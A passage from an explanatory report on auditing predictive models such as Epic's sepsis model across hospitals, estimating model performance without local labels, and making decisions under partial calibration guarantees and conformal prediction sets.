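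Guy and colleagues found that without this adjustment, the worst result across groups was mostly noise. They also suggest generating groups automatically by splitting patients at the median of randomly chosen characteristics, such as age and then blood pressure. The more groups a hospital checks, the more false alarms it will get, so when a group fails, the hospital should retest it on new patients before changing the model for that group.

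### Epic's sepsis model at four health systems

The largest audit of Epic's second sepsis model shows how much results can differ between sites, even after each site has tuned the model on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. The researchers defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria and, at each site, found the cutoff that would flag 60% of cases before they met those criteria.

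| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score cutoff that flags 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
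| Flagged encounters that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

A hospital could not safely use another's cutoff. A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three systems. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model recognises sepsis better when patients arrive with it than when they develop it in hospital. Michigan and Oregon, the two systems with the lowest AUROC, contributed data only from large referral hospitals, whose patients tend to have more complex conditions.

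The figures are enough to roughly calculate decision loss for the hospital described earlier, which considers a missed case 12 times as bad as an unnecessary assessment. We assume the hospital carries out one assessment for each flagged encounter.

| Loss per encounter | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess no one | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Assess flagged patients | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
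| Reduction | 27% | 45% | 46% | 42% |

At every site, assessing everyone would have a loss of more than 0.9, so the alert is the best of the three policies. AUROC is a poor guide to how much the alert helps. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but the alert reduced the loss by a slightly larger share at Oregon.

These results leave out some of the hardest cases. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. A cutoff that flags 60% of the remaining cases flags 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. A hospital should count the excluded patients as missed when it calculates its own loss.

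The model was also running live, because the sites depended on sepsis alerts for patient care. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can therefore help create the label that makes it look correct. Wong and colleagues point out that sepsis rates did not change after the new model started, and that the previous version had already been sending alerts. Even so, patients with untreated sepsis would not appear as cases.

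The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of the encounters it flagged had sepsis. The researchers found no sign that performance differed by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond what differences in sepsis rates would explain.

Variation between hospitals is also common among Epic's other models. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. The table compares Epic's reported AUROC with the results of these studies. The sepsis figures are for the old version.

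| Model | Epic's figure | Average in outside studies | Range across sites and patient groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Epic's figure for the deterioration model was almost exactly right on average, but it would have misled several buyers. Some of the lowest results came from unusual groups, such as patients with COVID-19 or people receiving intravenous antibiotics at home. A hospital with a specialised population should therefore be especially wary of a general figure.

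### One verdict per patient or one per alert

The sepsis model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so an auditor has to decide what counts as one prediction. Tuttle and colleagues used Epic's general version of the model, without local tuning, and scored the same hospital visits in two ways.

In the patient-level analysis, each visit counted once. The researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who had it, and the highest score of the whole visit for everyone else. In the prediction-level analysis, they took the highest score from the previous two hours at every hour from the second onwards, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

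| | Patient level | Prediction level |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Alerts that were correct | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

For the hospital with a threshold of 7.7%, the benefit outweighs the burden if alerts lead to one assessment per visit, but not if a nurse has to carry out a full assessment after each alert. Wong and colleagues' results show the same reversal. Over a 12-hour horizon, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case, so only 3% to 5% of alerts were correct.

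Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level method is also biased in the model's favour. It ignores false alarms that occur more than eight hours before sepsis begins. Patients without sepsis also have shorter visits (a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis), which gives the model less time to raise a false alarm about them. The prediction-level method avoids these problems, but its results depend on the choice of time windows.

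Many hospitals silence further alerts for some hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, because early false alarms silenced the alerts that would have come just before sepsis began. Wong and colleagues found that the same policy greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. A hospital should therefore audit the whole rule it plans to use, including any silencing, and count losses in units of the work its staff will do.

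### What an audit can miss

Rare errors can dominate the true loss without appearing in the sample. Suppose one patient in 2,000 has an unrecorded allergy that makes the treatment fatal, and the hospital would assign each such death a loss of 1,000. The allergy could add as much as 0.5 to the average loss per patient, nearly half of what Hospital A lost in its audit. But there is a 61% chance that an audit of 1,000 patients will include no one with the allergy. If an audit of that size finds no errors of a given kind, their true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. For harms like these, a hospital has to rely on separate safeguards, such as an allergy check, and on reviewing individual cases.

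A silent run also measures outcomes under existing care. If clinicians already recognise a patient's infection and treat it in time, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and the model's warning will look like a mistake. Other warnings are correct but change nothing because clinicians have already acted. Wong and colleagues checked for such late warnings by counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and the median warning time ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. Neither a silent run nor this study could show whether those hours would improve a patient's outcome, because that depends on the treatment.

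The audit result applies to the patients, model version and clinical practice at the time, and any of these may change before the hospital finishes collecting outcomes.

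## Estimating performance when local outcomes are missing

Many decision-makers have to choose a model before they can audit it on local outcomes. A bank that wants to know how well a model predicts default on five-year loans would wait years for a full answer. A hospital that wants to check an X-ray model needs radiologists to label its images, and *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante, 2026) points out that radiologists' time is costly and often unavailable. Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether an applicant the bank turned down would have repaid. The decision-maker then has only its own inputs, the model's predictions for them, and whatever labelled records the provider can share from the source population.

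### Identical inputs, opposite outcomes

Suppose a model flags 400 of a hospital's 1,000 patients for treatment. If those 400 are ill and the other 600 are healthy, the model is right about every patient. But another population with exactly the same ages, test results and scans could have the opposite outcomes, and the model would then be wrong about every patient. Hospital A assigns a loss of 9 to a missed case and 1 to a needless treatment, so its average loss per patient would be 0 in the first population and (600 × 9 + 400 × 1)/1,000 = 5.8 in the second.

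A method that uses only inputs, predictions and source records gives the same estimate in both cases because those data are the same. In at least one case, the estimate is off by at least 50 percentage points for accuracy, or at least 2.9 for loss.

The problem also arises with ordinary shifts, although no real disease behaves like the second population. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the data determine an arbitrary model's accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift are strong enough to determine the probability of each outcome for each input. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible predictor, and no single method can work for both covariate shift and label shift.

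The earlier example of a model that flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones shows why. Suppose 10% of the provider's patients are ill, the model flags 11.4% of the hospital's patients, and the flag is the only information available.

| | Source | Hospital, if label shift | Hospital, if covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 17% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Ill | 10% | 2% | 7.5% |
| Ill but not flagged | 2% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
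| Flagged but healthy | 9% | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| Accuracy | 89% | 89.8% | 91.8% |
| Hospital A's loss per patient | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

The hospital's data are the same in the last two columns, but the loss is nearly twice as high under covariate shift, where outcomes depend on inputs as they did before. Accuracy is also higher under covariate shift, so even a perfect estimate of accuracy could mislead a hospital about its loss. Leest and colleagues note that most estimation methods assume covariate shift.

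### Averaging the model's confidence

The simplest estimate of a model's accuracy is its average confidence over all cases, where confidence is the highest probability the model assigns to any outcome in a case. If a model is 90% confident in half of its answers and 70% confident in the rest, its estimated accuracy is 80%. The estimate is correct if the model is calibrated on the target population.

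Under the same assumption, the decision-maker can estimate any decision loss by computing it from the predictions. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) uses this assumption to estimate the numbers of false positives and false negatives, and *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) applies it to other measures that depend on these counts. The estimated loss is right only if the promise of accurate loss estimation already holds locally. For Hospital A, the estimated loss is 0.55, while the actual loss is 1.09. The estimated accuracy at a 50% threshold is 85%, while the actual accuracy is 79%, which looks like a much smaller mistake.

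Garg and colleagues warn that neural networks calibrated on source data are seldom calibrated on a new population. Recalibrating for the target first doesn't avoid the problem, because Moreo proves that a perfect method for calibrating a model under shift, estimating how common the outcome is or predicting accuracy would also solve the other two problems.

A common variant takes the model's accuracy on source data and subtracts the drop in its average confidence from source to target data. This corrects for overconfidence if the model is overconfident by the same amount on both.

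### Thresholding confidence

Garg and colleagues propose counting low-confidence cases instead:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled source cases that it did not train on.
2. Find the confidence level that the same share of source cases falls below.
3. Estimate the target error as the share of target cases below that level.

If the model is wrong on 150 of 1,000 source cases, the provider finds the confidence threshold that exactly 150 of those cases fall below, say 72%. If 240 of the hospital's 1,000 cases fall below 72%, the estimated error rate is 24%. The method assumes only that the number of cases below the threshold matches the number of errors at the hospital, as it does in the source data. It doesn't require the cases below the threshold to be the ones the model gets wrong.

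Garg and colleagues work out when this holds in a simple artificial problem, where a model relies on one dependable input and one that happened to correlate with the outcome in the source data. The threshold stays correct if only the second input's link to the outcome changes, but the estimate is too optimistic if the dependable input's values become less extreme.

In their experiments, the method usually estimated accuracy much more accurately than average confidence did. The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling.

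| Target data | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of ImageNet categories | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, kinds seen in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the target data had the same categories as the training data, but those categories included kinds of animal or object that the training data lacked. A hospital could face errors of this size if its patients have forms of a disease that were missing from the provider's training data.

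Thresholded confidence estimates how many mistakes a model makes, but not which kind, so it cannot by itself estimate Hospital A's loss. A provider could estimate each kind by setting separate thresholds for patients the model flags and patients it doesn't, but Garg and colleagues tested the method only for estimating accuracy.

### Agreement between models

When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, and counting disagreements doesn't require labels. The simplest way to estimate error from disagreement is to train two models on the same data with different random starting points, then use their rate of disagreement on the target data as the estimate. This method fails if the models make the same mistakes.

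In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) took many models and plotted how often each pair agreed on target data against how often it agreed on source data. They plotted these rates after a *probit* transformation, which converts a percentage to the corresponding point on a normal curve. On many datasets the points fell close to a straight line, and when they did, the models' accuracies fell on almost the same line. An analyst can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no target labels, and use it to convert source accuracy into target accuracy.

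For photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. A model with 90% accuracy on clear photographs has a probit value of 1.28. The line converts this to 0.88, which corresponds to 81% accuracy on the foggy photographs. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80%. A refinement also uses each model's agreement with the others on the target data, and needs at least three models.

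An analyst can check whether the points form a line before trusting the estimate. In most tests where they formed a line, the refined method was wrong by about 2 percentage points or less. They did not form a line for images of cancer tissue from a new hospital, and the error there was 5.5 percentage points. Thresholded confidence and average confidence still did worse on those images, with errors of 11.9 and 13.3.

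However, nobody has shown why agreement and accuracy fall on the same line, and Baek and colleagues found that they do so only for neural networks. For random forests and logistic regression, the two lines had different slopes, so the method is unsuitable for many models built on patient records. The method also needs several models, and a hospital usually gets only one. The provider could save copies of the model at different stages of a single training run, which gave errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points in two tests. Like thresholded confidence, the method estimates only accuracy.

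### Matching selected moments

Importance weighting can estimate any decision loss, but the weights are hard to estimate when there are many inputs. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, avoid estimating the full ratio between the two populations. They choose some statistics of the inputs, Φ(x), and look for the weights closest to equal that make the weighted source averages match those of the target:

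minimise KL(weighted source ‖ source), subject to weighted average of Φ = target average of Φ

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The solution gives record i a weight proportional to exp(ξ · Φ(xᵢ)), where ξ has one number for each statistic. Keeping the weights close to equal prevents a few records from dominating the estimate.

Matching only averages would make a hospital whose patients have either very low or very high potassium look identical to one whose patients are all near normal. Amoukou and colleagues therefore divide each input, and the model's prediction, into 10 ranges and match the share of cases in each. This can still miss changes in how inputs combine. If two hospitals have equal shares of over-75s and of emergency patients, but at one of them most over-75s are emergency patients, the method would detect the difference only if the predictions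 also changed.

They prove that if the statistics capture every way in which two models of the chosen type can disagree, the estimate is wrong by at most λ, the lowest combined error that a single model of that type can achieve on the weighted source and the target. If no model of that type works well on both, λ is large and the bound gives little information about the estimate's error. Measuring λ would require outcomes from the target.

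They tested the method with boosted decision trees on tabular data and compared it with weights from a classifier that distinguishes source from target records. The loss was the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so it ranges from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| What changed | Rise in true loss | Error of Entropic Projection Alignment | Error of classifier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
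| Mix of one input | 0.11–0.21 | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| Mix of one input, and outcome frequency | 0.08–0.15 | 0.031 | 0.128 |
| Mix of one input, and outcome frequency | 0.27–0.34 | 0.064 | 0.249 |
| US state and year, when predicting income | 0.24–0.34 | 0.055 | 0.167 |

When only the distribution of one input changed, the method detected 77% of the shifts that made the model worse. A hospital could substitute its own decision loss, but these experiments do not show how accurate the resulting estimate would be.

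*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proposes a method for cases where a few inputs change together with the outcome. It shows that the data are enough to determine the model's performance if the unchanged inputs are weakly correlated. In tests by Amoukou and colleagues, Entropic Projection Alignment was usually more accurate than this earlier method.

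### Estimates are often too optimistic

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for estimating performance on 18 shifts in image data. The average error was 14.9 points for disagreement between two models, 12.3 for average confidence and about 8.5 for thresholded confidence. The paper's own method, which uses a large general-purpose image model as a second opinion, had the lowest average error, at 6.5 points. On handwritten digits, though, that method was off by 12.4 points and average confidence by only 2.0.

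Published errors also depend heavily on which models researchers test. On new photographs in the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, thresholded confidence was off by 1.2 points in Baek and colleagues' experiments, 2.9 in Garg and colleagues' and 12.7 in Li and colleagues'. Li and colleagues included models from different stages of training, which may explain much of the difference.

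These methods tend to overestimate accuracy, which is the more dangerous error. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that with ordinary training methods, thresholded confidence overestimated accuracy on 70% of the shifts they tested, and average confidence did so on 88%. When thresholded confidence was too optimistic, it was off by 8.4 points on average. The overestimates grew as true accuracy fell, which is when a warning would have been most useful. Adding a safety margin based on other datasets did not fully solve the problem.

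*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) links this optimism to changes in how often the model predicts each category. It proposes comparing the predicted category frequencies with those in the training data, which makes sense only if the training frequencies still apply.

Ranking several models may be easier than estimating how well any of them works. Larrea and colleagues ranked six X-ray models for detecting pneumonia at a new institution. They grouped the images by predicted probability, labelled each group first as "ill" and then as "healthy", and checked which label produced a better classifier for the source data. A clear difference suggests that the group is mostly ill or mostly healthy. With a small classifier trained on top of each model, the ranking matched the true one except that two adjacent models were swapped.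 Ranking the models by their performance on source data was perfect in one of three tests, as good as the new method in another and worse in the third. Neither ranking shows whether even the best model is good enough to use.

### Searching for a damaging rival

A cautious buyer may prefer an upper limit on the error to a best guess. Rosenfeld and Garg start from an identity. For a model h and any other labelling rule h′, they define the *disagreement discrepancy* as:

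Δ(h, h′) = disagreement on the target − disagreement on the source

If h′ is the true labelling rule, disagreement is simply error, so the target error equals the source error plus Δ. The true rule is unknown in the target. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a rival model to agree with h on source data and disagree with it as often as possible on target data. If the truth is no more damaging than this rival, then with probability 1 − δ:

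target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, h′) + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T))

Here Δ is measured on the samples, and n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target cases. Suppose a model has a source error of 10%, and the worst rival disagrees with it on 3% of source cases and 20% of target cases. With 5,000 cases from each population and δ = 0.01, the bound is 10 + 17 + 4.8, or about 32%. With 1,000 cases from each, the last term would be 10.7 points.

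Rosenfeld and Garg restrict the rival to simple functions of either the network's internal features or its final outputs. They tested the bound on 11 image datasets. *Domain-adversarial* training, in the last column, is designed to make the network's internal features similar for source and target cases.

| Version | Ordinary training: average gap from true error | Ordinary training: bound held | Domain-adversarial training: bound held |
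|---|---|---|---|
| Rival uses internal features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |
| Rival uses final outputs | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 75% |
| Final outputs, without the last term | 8.3 points | 76% | 42% |

Domain-adversarial training makes source and target cases hard to tell apart, which would explain the failures. A rival model that can't distinguish the two can't agree with the provider's model on source cases while disagreeing with it on target cases. A buyer should ask whether the provider trained its model this way.

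Unlabelled data cannot confirm that the true labelling rule is less damaging than the rival. *ODD* (2025) generalises the bound with an extra term that is zero if the same labelling rule applies in both populations, but checking this requires target labels. The search for the rival can also miss the worst one. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that this can happen with existing training losses even when data are unlimited, which would make the bound too low.

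The bound is also on the error rate rather than the decision loss. The two are the same for Hospital B, which assigns a loss of 1 to either error. For Hospital A, a 32% error rate could mean a loss of up to 2.9 per patient, and that limit is of little use because treating everyone loses 0.79.

### Certifying or refusing

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the algorithm decline to answer. It receives labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases, and either rejects or returns a classifier. It has to meet two conditions, each with high probability:

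- *Soundness*: if it accepts, the classifier's target error is at most a constant times λ, plus a chosen tolerance ε.
- *Completeness*: if the inputs have the same distribution in both populations, it accepts. Without this condition, an algorithm could be sound by always rejecting.

Here λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule in the class achieves. One method compares the *moments* of the source and target data, which are averages of products of inputs, up to some degree k. If they match, the method fits a polynomial to the source data and uses the polynomial's sign as the prediction. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so when enough moments match, the average of that squared difference is about the same in both populations. Small errors in the source therefore remain small in the target.

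The impossibility still applies to this guarantee. Suppose a hospital's inputs are distributed exactly like the provider's, but a fifth of its patients have the opposite outcome from identical patients in the source. The algorithm accepts, as completeness requires. Every rule is wrong about that fifth in one population or the other, so λ is at least 20%. The certificate remains formally true, but nobody can calculate λ without target outcomes. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can remove the dependence on λ.

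These methods are still far from covering the models that hospitals buy. They return their own classifier rather than certifying an existing one. The theorems assume that the source inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a normal one, and cover simple rules such as linear boundaries and decision trees. With 100 input variables, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4. Completeness guarantees acceptance only when the inputs have not changed, so the test may reject a hospital whose patients differ in harmless ways.

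*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict quantities. If the algorithm accepts, the root-mean-square error on the target is at most the sum of the lowest achievable source error, λ and ε. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth units and bounded, well-behaved source inputs, the running time is polynomial. For general deeper networks, it grows exponentially as ε shrinks. The algorithm fits these functions with polynomial regression, so it does not certify a network that a provider has already trained in the usual way.

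### Choosing a method

A hospital should choose according to what it believes has changed, using evidence such as differences in referrals, equipment or disease rates.

| What the hospital believes | Method to try | Estimates its decision loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of inputs changed | Weighting, or Entropic Projection Alignment for tabular data | Yes |
| Only the frequency of the outcome changed | Estimate the new frequency, then apply the source true- and false-positive rates | Yes |
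| A few inputs changed along with the outcome | Entropic Projection Alignment | Yes |
| The model is still calibrated | Average confidence | Yes |
| Images look different but show familiar kinds of case | Thresholded confidence, or agreement if the points form a line | No, accuracy only |
| The same labelling rule applies, and a cautious figure is needed | Disagreement discrepancy | Only if all errors cost the same |
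| The same inputs now lead to different outcomes | Collect labels | Yes |

If two beliefs are plausible, the hospital can compute the estimate under each. If the estimates lead to different decisions, the hospital needs local outcomes to choose between them.

The hospital may not need many labelled cases. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from a random sample of 25 labelled cases is off by about 6.5 points on average, the same as the best method in Li and colleagues' comparison. The sample estimate is also not systematically optimistic, and the hospital can calculate its margin of error. Thresholded confidence was off by only 0.8 points on new ImageNet photographs, and matching that would take about 1,600 labels, but the hospital would not know in advance that the method would do as well on its own data.

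The same is true of decision loss. With 100 labelled patients, Hospital A's estimate would typically be off by about 0.2, while the loss it computed from the predictions was off by 0.54. A sample this small works because 9% of the hospital's patients are missed cases. If only one patient in 500 were a missed case, a sample of 100 would usually contain none, and the hospital would need a full audit.

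Unlabelled data can reduce the number of labelled cases needed to estimate performance. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) estimates performance from as few as 10 labels by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of scores among positive and negative cases. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) instead selects the cases that contribute most to the uncertainty for labelling, and warns that the error of a label-free estimate may grow steadily over time.

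A hospital that wants to average the labelled losses directly should choose which cases to label at random. The outcomes that arrive first or cost least to collect usually come from an unrepresentative group, such as patients whose lesions looked suspicious enough for a biopsy. A few dozen randomly chosen patients, followed up properly, may be more informative than thousands from such a group.

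## Choosing actions when the guarantee is partial

Hospital A may have to act before anyone has corrected its model. It could trust the predictions and choose the best response to them. It could ignore them and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss, which is to treat everyone, because a needless treatment has a loss of 1 and a missed case has a loss of 9. It could also choose something in between, basing its level of caution on the provider's guarantee.

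### The worst case that a guarantee allows

*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* treats a calibration guarantee as a limit on what the truth could be. Let q(p) be the actual frequency of the outcome among cases with prediction p. The provider guarantees that the errors average to zero when weighted by each of several test functions h₁, ..., h_k:

E[hᵢ(p) × (q(p) − p)] = 0

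Every q that satisfies these equations is a possible truth. If Q is the set of them, the cautious decision-maker looks for the rule a that solves:

min over a of max over q in Q of E[ℓ(a(p), q(p))]

Here ℓ(a, q) is the expected loss of action a when the outcome has probability q. The solution is always a best response, but to a less favourable probability than the prediction. For each p, the decision-maker finds the probability r that maximises

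L(r) − r × [λ₁h₁(p) + ... + λ_k h_k(p)]

and acts as if r were true. L(r) is the lowest expected loss that any action achieves at probability r. The numbers λ come from a convex optimisation, which computers solve easily, and they keep the worst case within the guarantee.

Suppose the provider can guarantee only that the hospitals' model is right on average. The model gives 600 patients a 5% risk and 400 a 30% risk, so 150 of the 1,000 are ill, but the guarantee doesn't determine how many of them are in each group.

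| Hospital A's rule | Loss if the predictions are right | Highest loss the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the predictions and treat the 400 | 550 | 1,750 |
| Treat everyone | 850 | 850 |

The 1,750 arises if all 150 ill patients are in the untreated group. The cautious rule acts as if everyone had a 15% risk, so it treats them all. If the provider instead calibrates the model within bins, the cautious rule uses the average prediction in each bin.

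Decision calibration is already enough to make the cautious rule identical to the best response, rather than only moving it gradually closer as the guarantee gets stronger. The paper uses a slightly stricter version from 2023, which requires predictions to be right on average among all the cases that lead to each action. The best response then has the same average loss under every possible truth. Any other rule loses at least as much if the predictions are right, which is always one of the possibilities, so no other rule can have a lower worst case, and further calibration doesn't change this.

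A better rule may still exist. Suppose Hospital A treats 200 patients with a predicted risk of 20% and 200 with a predicted risk of 40%, and 30% of the 400 are ill, as decision calibration requires. The true risks could be 0% and 60%, in which case the hospital should leave the first 200 untreated. But it cannot know this, and if the predictions are right, leaving these patients untreated would increase its loss by 200.

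A buyer that cannot influence the provider may still get a weak guarantee from ordinary training. If a neural network has a linear final layer and training fully minimises squared error, its errors average to zero when weighted by its predictions. The paper tests the cautious rule for this guarantee on two datasets, one in which a bicycle-hire manager chooses among three staffing levels and another in which an investor chooses among three levels of investment in Californian housing. The table shows average utility, so higher is better.

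| | Bicycles: best response | Bicycles: cautious rule | Housing: best response | Housing: cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in population | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for the best response | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |
| Worst case for the cautious rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |

Without a shift, caution reduced utility by 2% for bicycles and 4% for housing. Under the shift most harmful to the best response, it raised utility by 5% for bicycles and 7% for housing. If these were the only two possibilities, the manager would need to put the chance of the harmful shift above 37%, and the investor above 45%, to expect caution to raise utility on average. The researchers made the shifts as damaging as the guarantee allowed, so the experiments do not show how often a real change would be this harmful. A real change could also break the guarantee.

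### Moving the threshold

Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, study yes-or-no decisions where the actual frequency at every prediction is within α of that prediction. They look for the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best threshold in hindsight. If t is the usual threshold, the adjusted one is:

- 0 if t is at most α/2
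- 2t − α if t is between α/2 and α
- t if t is between α and 1 − α

The rule for high thresholds mirrors this one. Hospital A's threshold is 10%, so with α = 0.05 it stays at 10%. A patient just below the threshold could have a risk of 15%, and leaving them untreated would then lose 9 × 0.15 − 0.85 = 0.5 more than treating them. A patient just above it could have a risk of 5%, and treating them would then lose 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5 more than leaving them untreated. These two regrets are equal, and lowering the threshold to 8% would reduce the first to 0.3 but raise the second to 0.7.

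The threshold moves only when α exceeds 0.10, because risks cannot fall below zero, so the regret from needless treatment stops growing. With α = 0.15, the threshold falls to 5%, and with α = 0.20, the hospital should treat everyone. The faulty model's largest error is 10 percentage points, so even a hospital that knew this would keep its threshold at 10% and leave the 600 low-scoring patients untreated.

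A hospital that compares the highest loss each action could bring, instead of the regret, gets a different threshold for treatment. With α = 0.05, treating a patient with prediction p could bring a loss of up to 1 − (p − 0.05), and not treating them could bring a loss of up to 9(p + 0.05). These are equal at p = 6%, so the hospital would treat from 6% upwards. It therefore has to decide whether to limit loss or regret.

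Rothblum and Yona also give a formula for when α limits only the average calibration error. Hospital A's threshold again stays at 10% until α reaches 0.10, but then drops to 1% at α = 0.11.

The researchers tested the adjusted thresholds on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, using a model that predicted death within six months. The version for average error helped when the model had little training data, but with more data, assuming a large α made decisions worse. The version for the largest error was often too cautious, even when they used the model's actual error. The adjustment was more useful for patients who had suffered a lack of oxygen, which the model did not take into account. The model was poorly calibrated for these patients, and at some thresholds using it was worse than using no model. Setting α to 0.2 effectively removed that harm.

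### Sets of possible outcomes

For a risk-averse decision-maker, who mainly wants to avoid very bad results, a provider can replace the list of probabilities with a *prediction set*, a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a stated probability, such as 90%. *Conformal prediction* builds such sets from any model:

1. Take labelled cases that the model did not train on, and score each by how surprising its outcome was. One such score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to that outcome.
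2. Find the cutoff. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, it is the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new patient, include every outcome whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

If the new patient comes from the same population, their score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. This holds no matter how poor the model is, but a poor model will produce large, uninformative sets.

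*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* shows how to act on a prediction set by choosing the action whose worst result within the set is best. Its main example is a chest X-ray, with this table of utilities.

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
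| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose the model gives a patient a 70% chance of being normal and a 30% chance of COVID-19. The best response is no action, with an expected utility of 7, compared with 5.2 for more tests. If the prediction set contains both conditions, a decision-maker following the cautious rule orders more tests, because their lowest possible utility is 4, compared with 0 for no action.

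Whenever the set contains the truth, the patient's utility is at least the worst value in the set. A 90% set therefore guarantees at least that value 90% of the time, averaged over patients. The paper also proves that, among policies that limit bad results in this way, the best one can always take the form of this rule applied to suitably chosen sets, so a provider can send only the sets without withholding anything useful. The sets have to suit the decision-maker's utilities, and they may not be the smallest ones available.

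In the X-ray experiment, the best response chose no action for over 60% of patients with COVID-19. The cautious rule, using 98% sets, did so for under 10%, and its average utility was less than 5% lower. Changing the utility table could have achieved part of this improvement. With the current utilities, a patient who is either normal or has COVID-19 gets no action unless the chance of COVID-19 is above 43%. If a missed case had a utility of −50 instead of 0, the best response would order tests once that chance reached about 9%. A hospital that is alarmed by its best response should first check whether it has understated the harm from its worst errors.

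### Sets for a different population

The conformal guarantee can fail when the population changes. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, tested it on measurements of aircraft wing noise. Intervals designed to contain the truth 90% of the time did so only 82.2% of the time after the researchers changed the mix of inputs. Applying importance weights to the labelled cases when finding the cutoff brought coverage back to 90.8%, and weights estimated with a classifier gave 91.0%. Weighting also made coverage vary more between trials, because it reduces the effective sample size.

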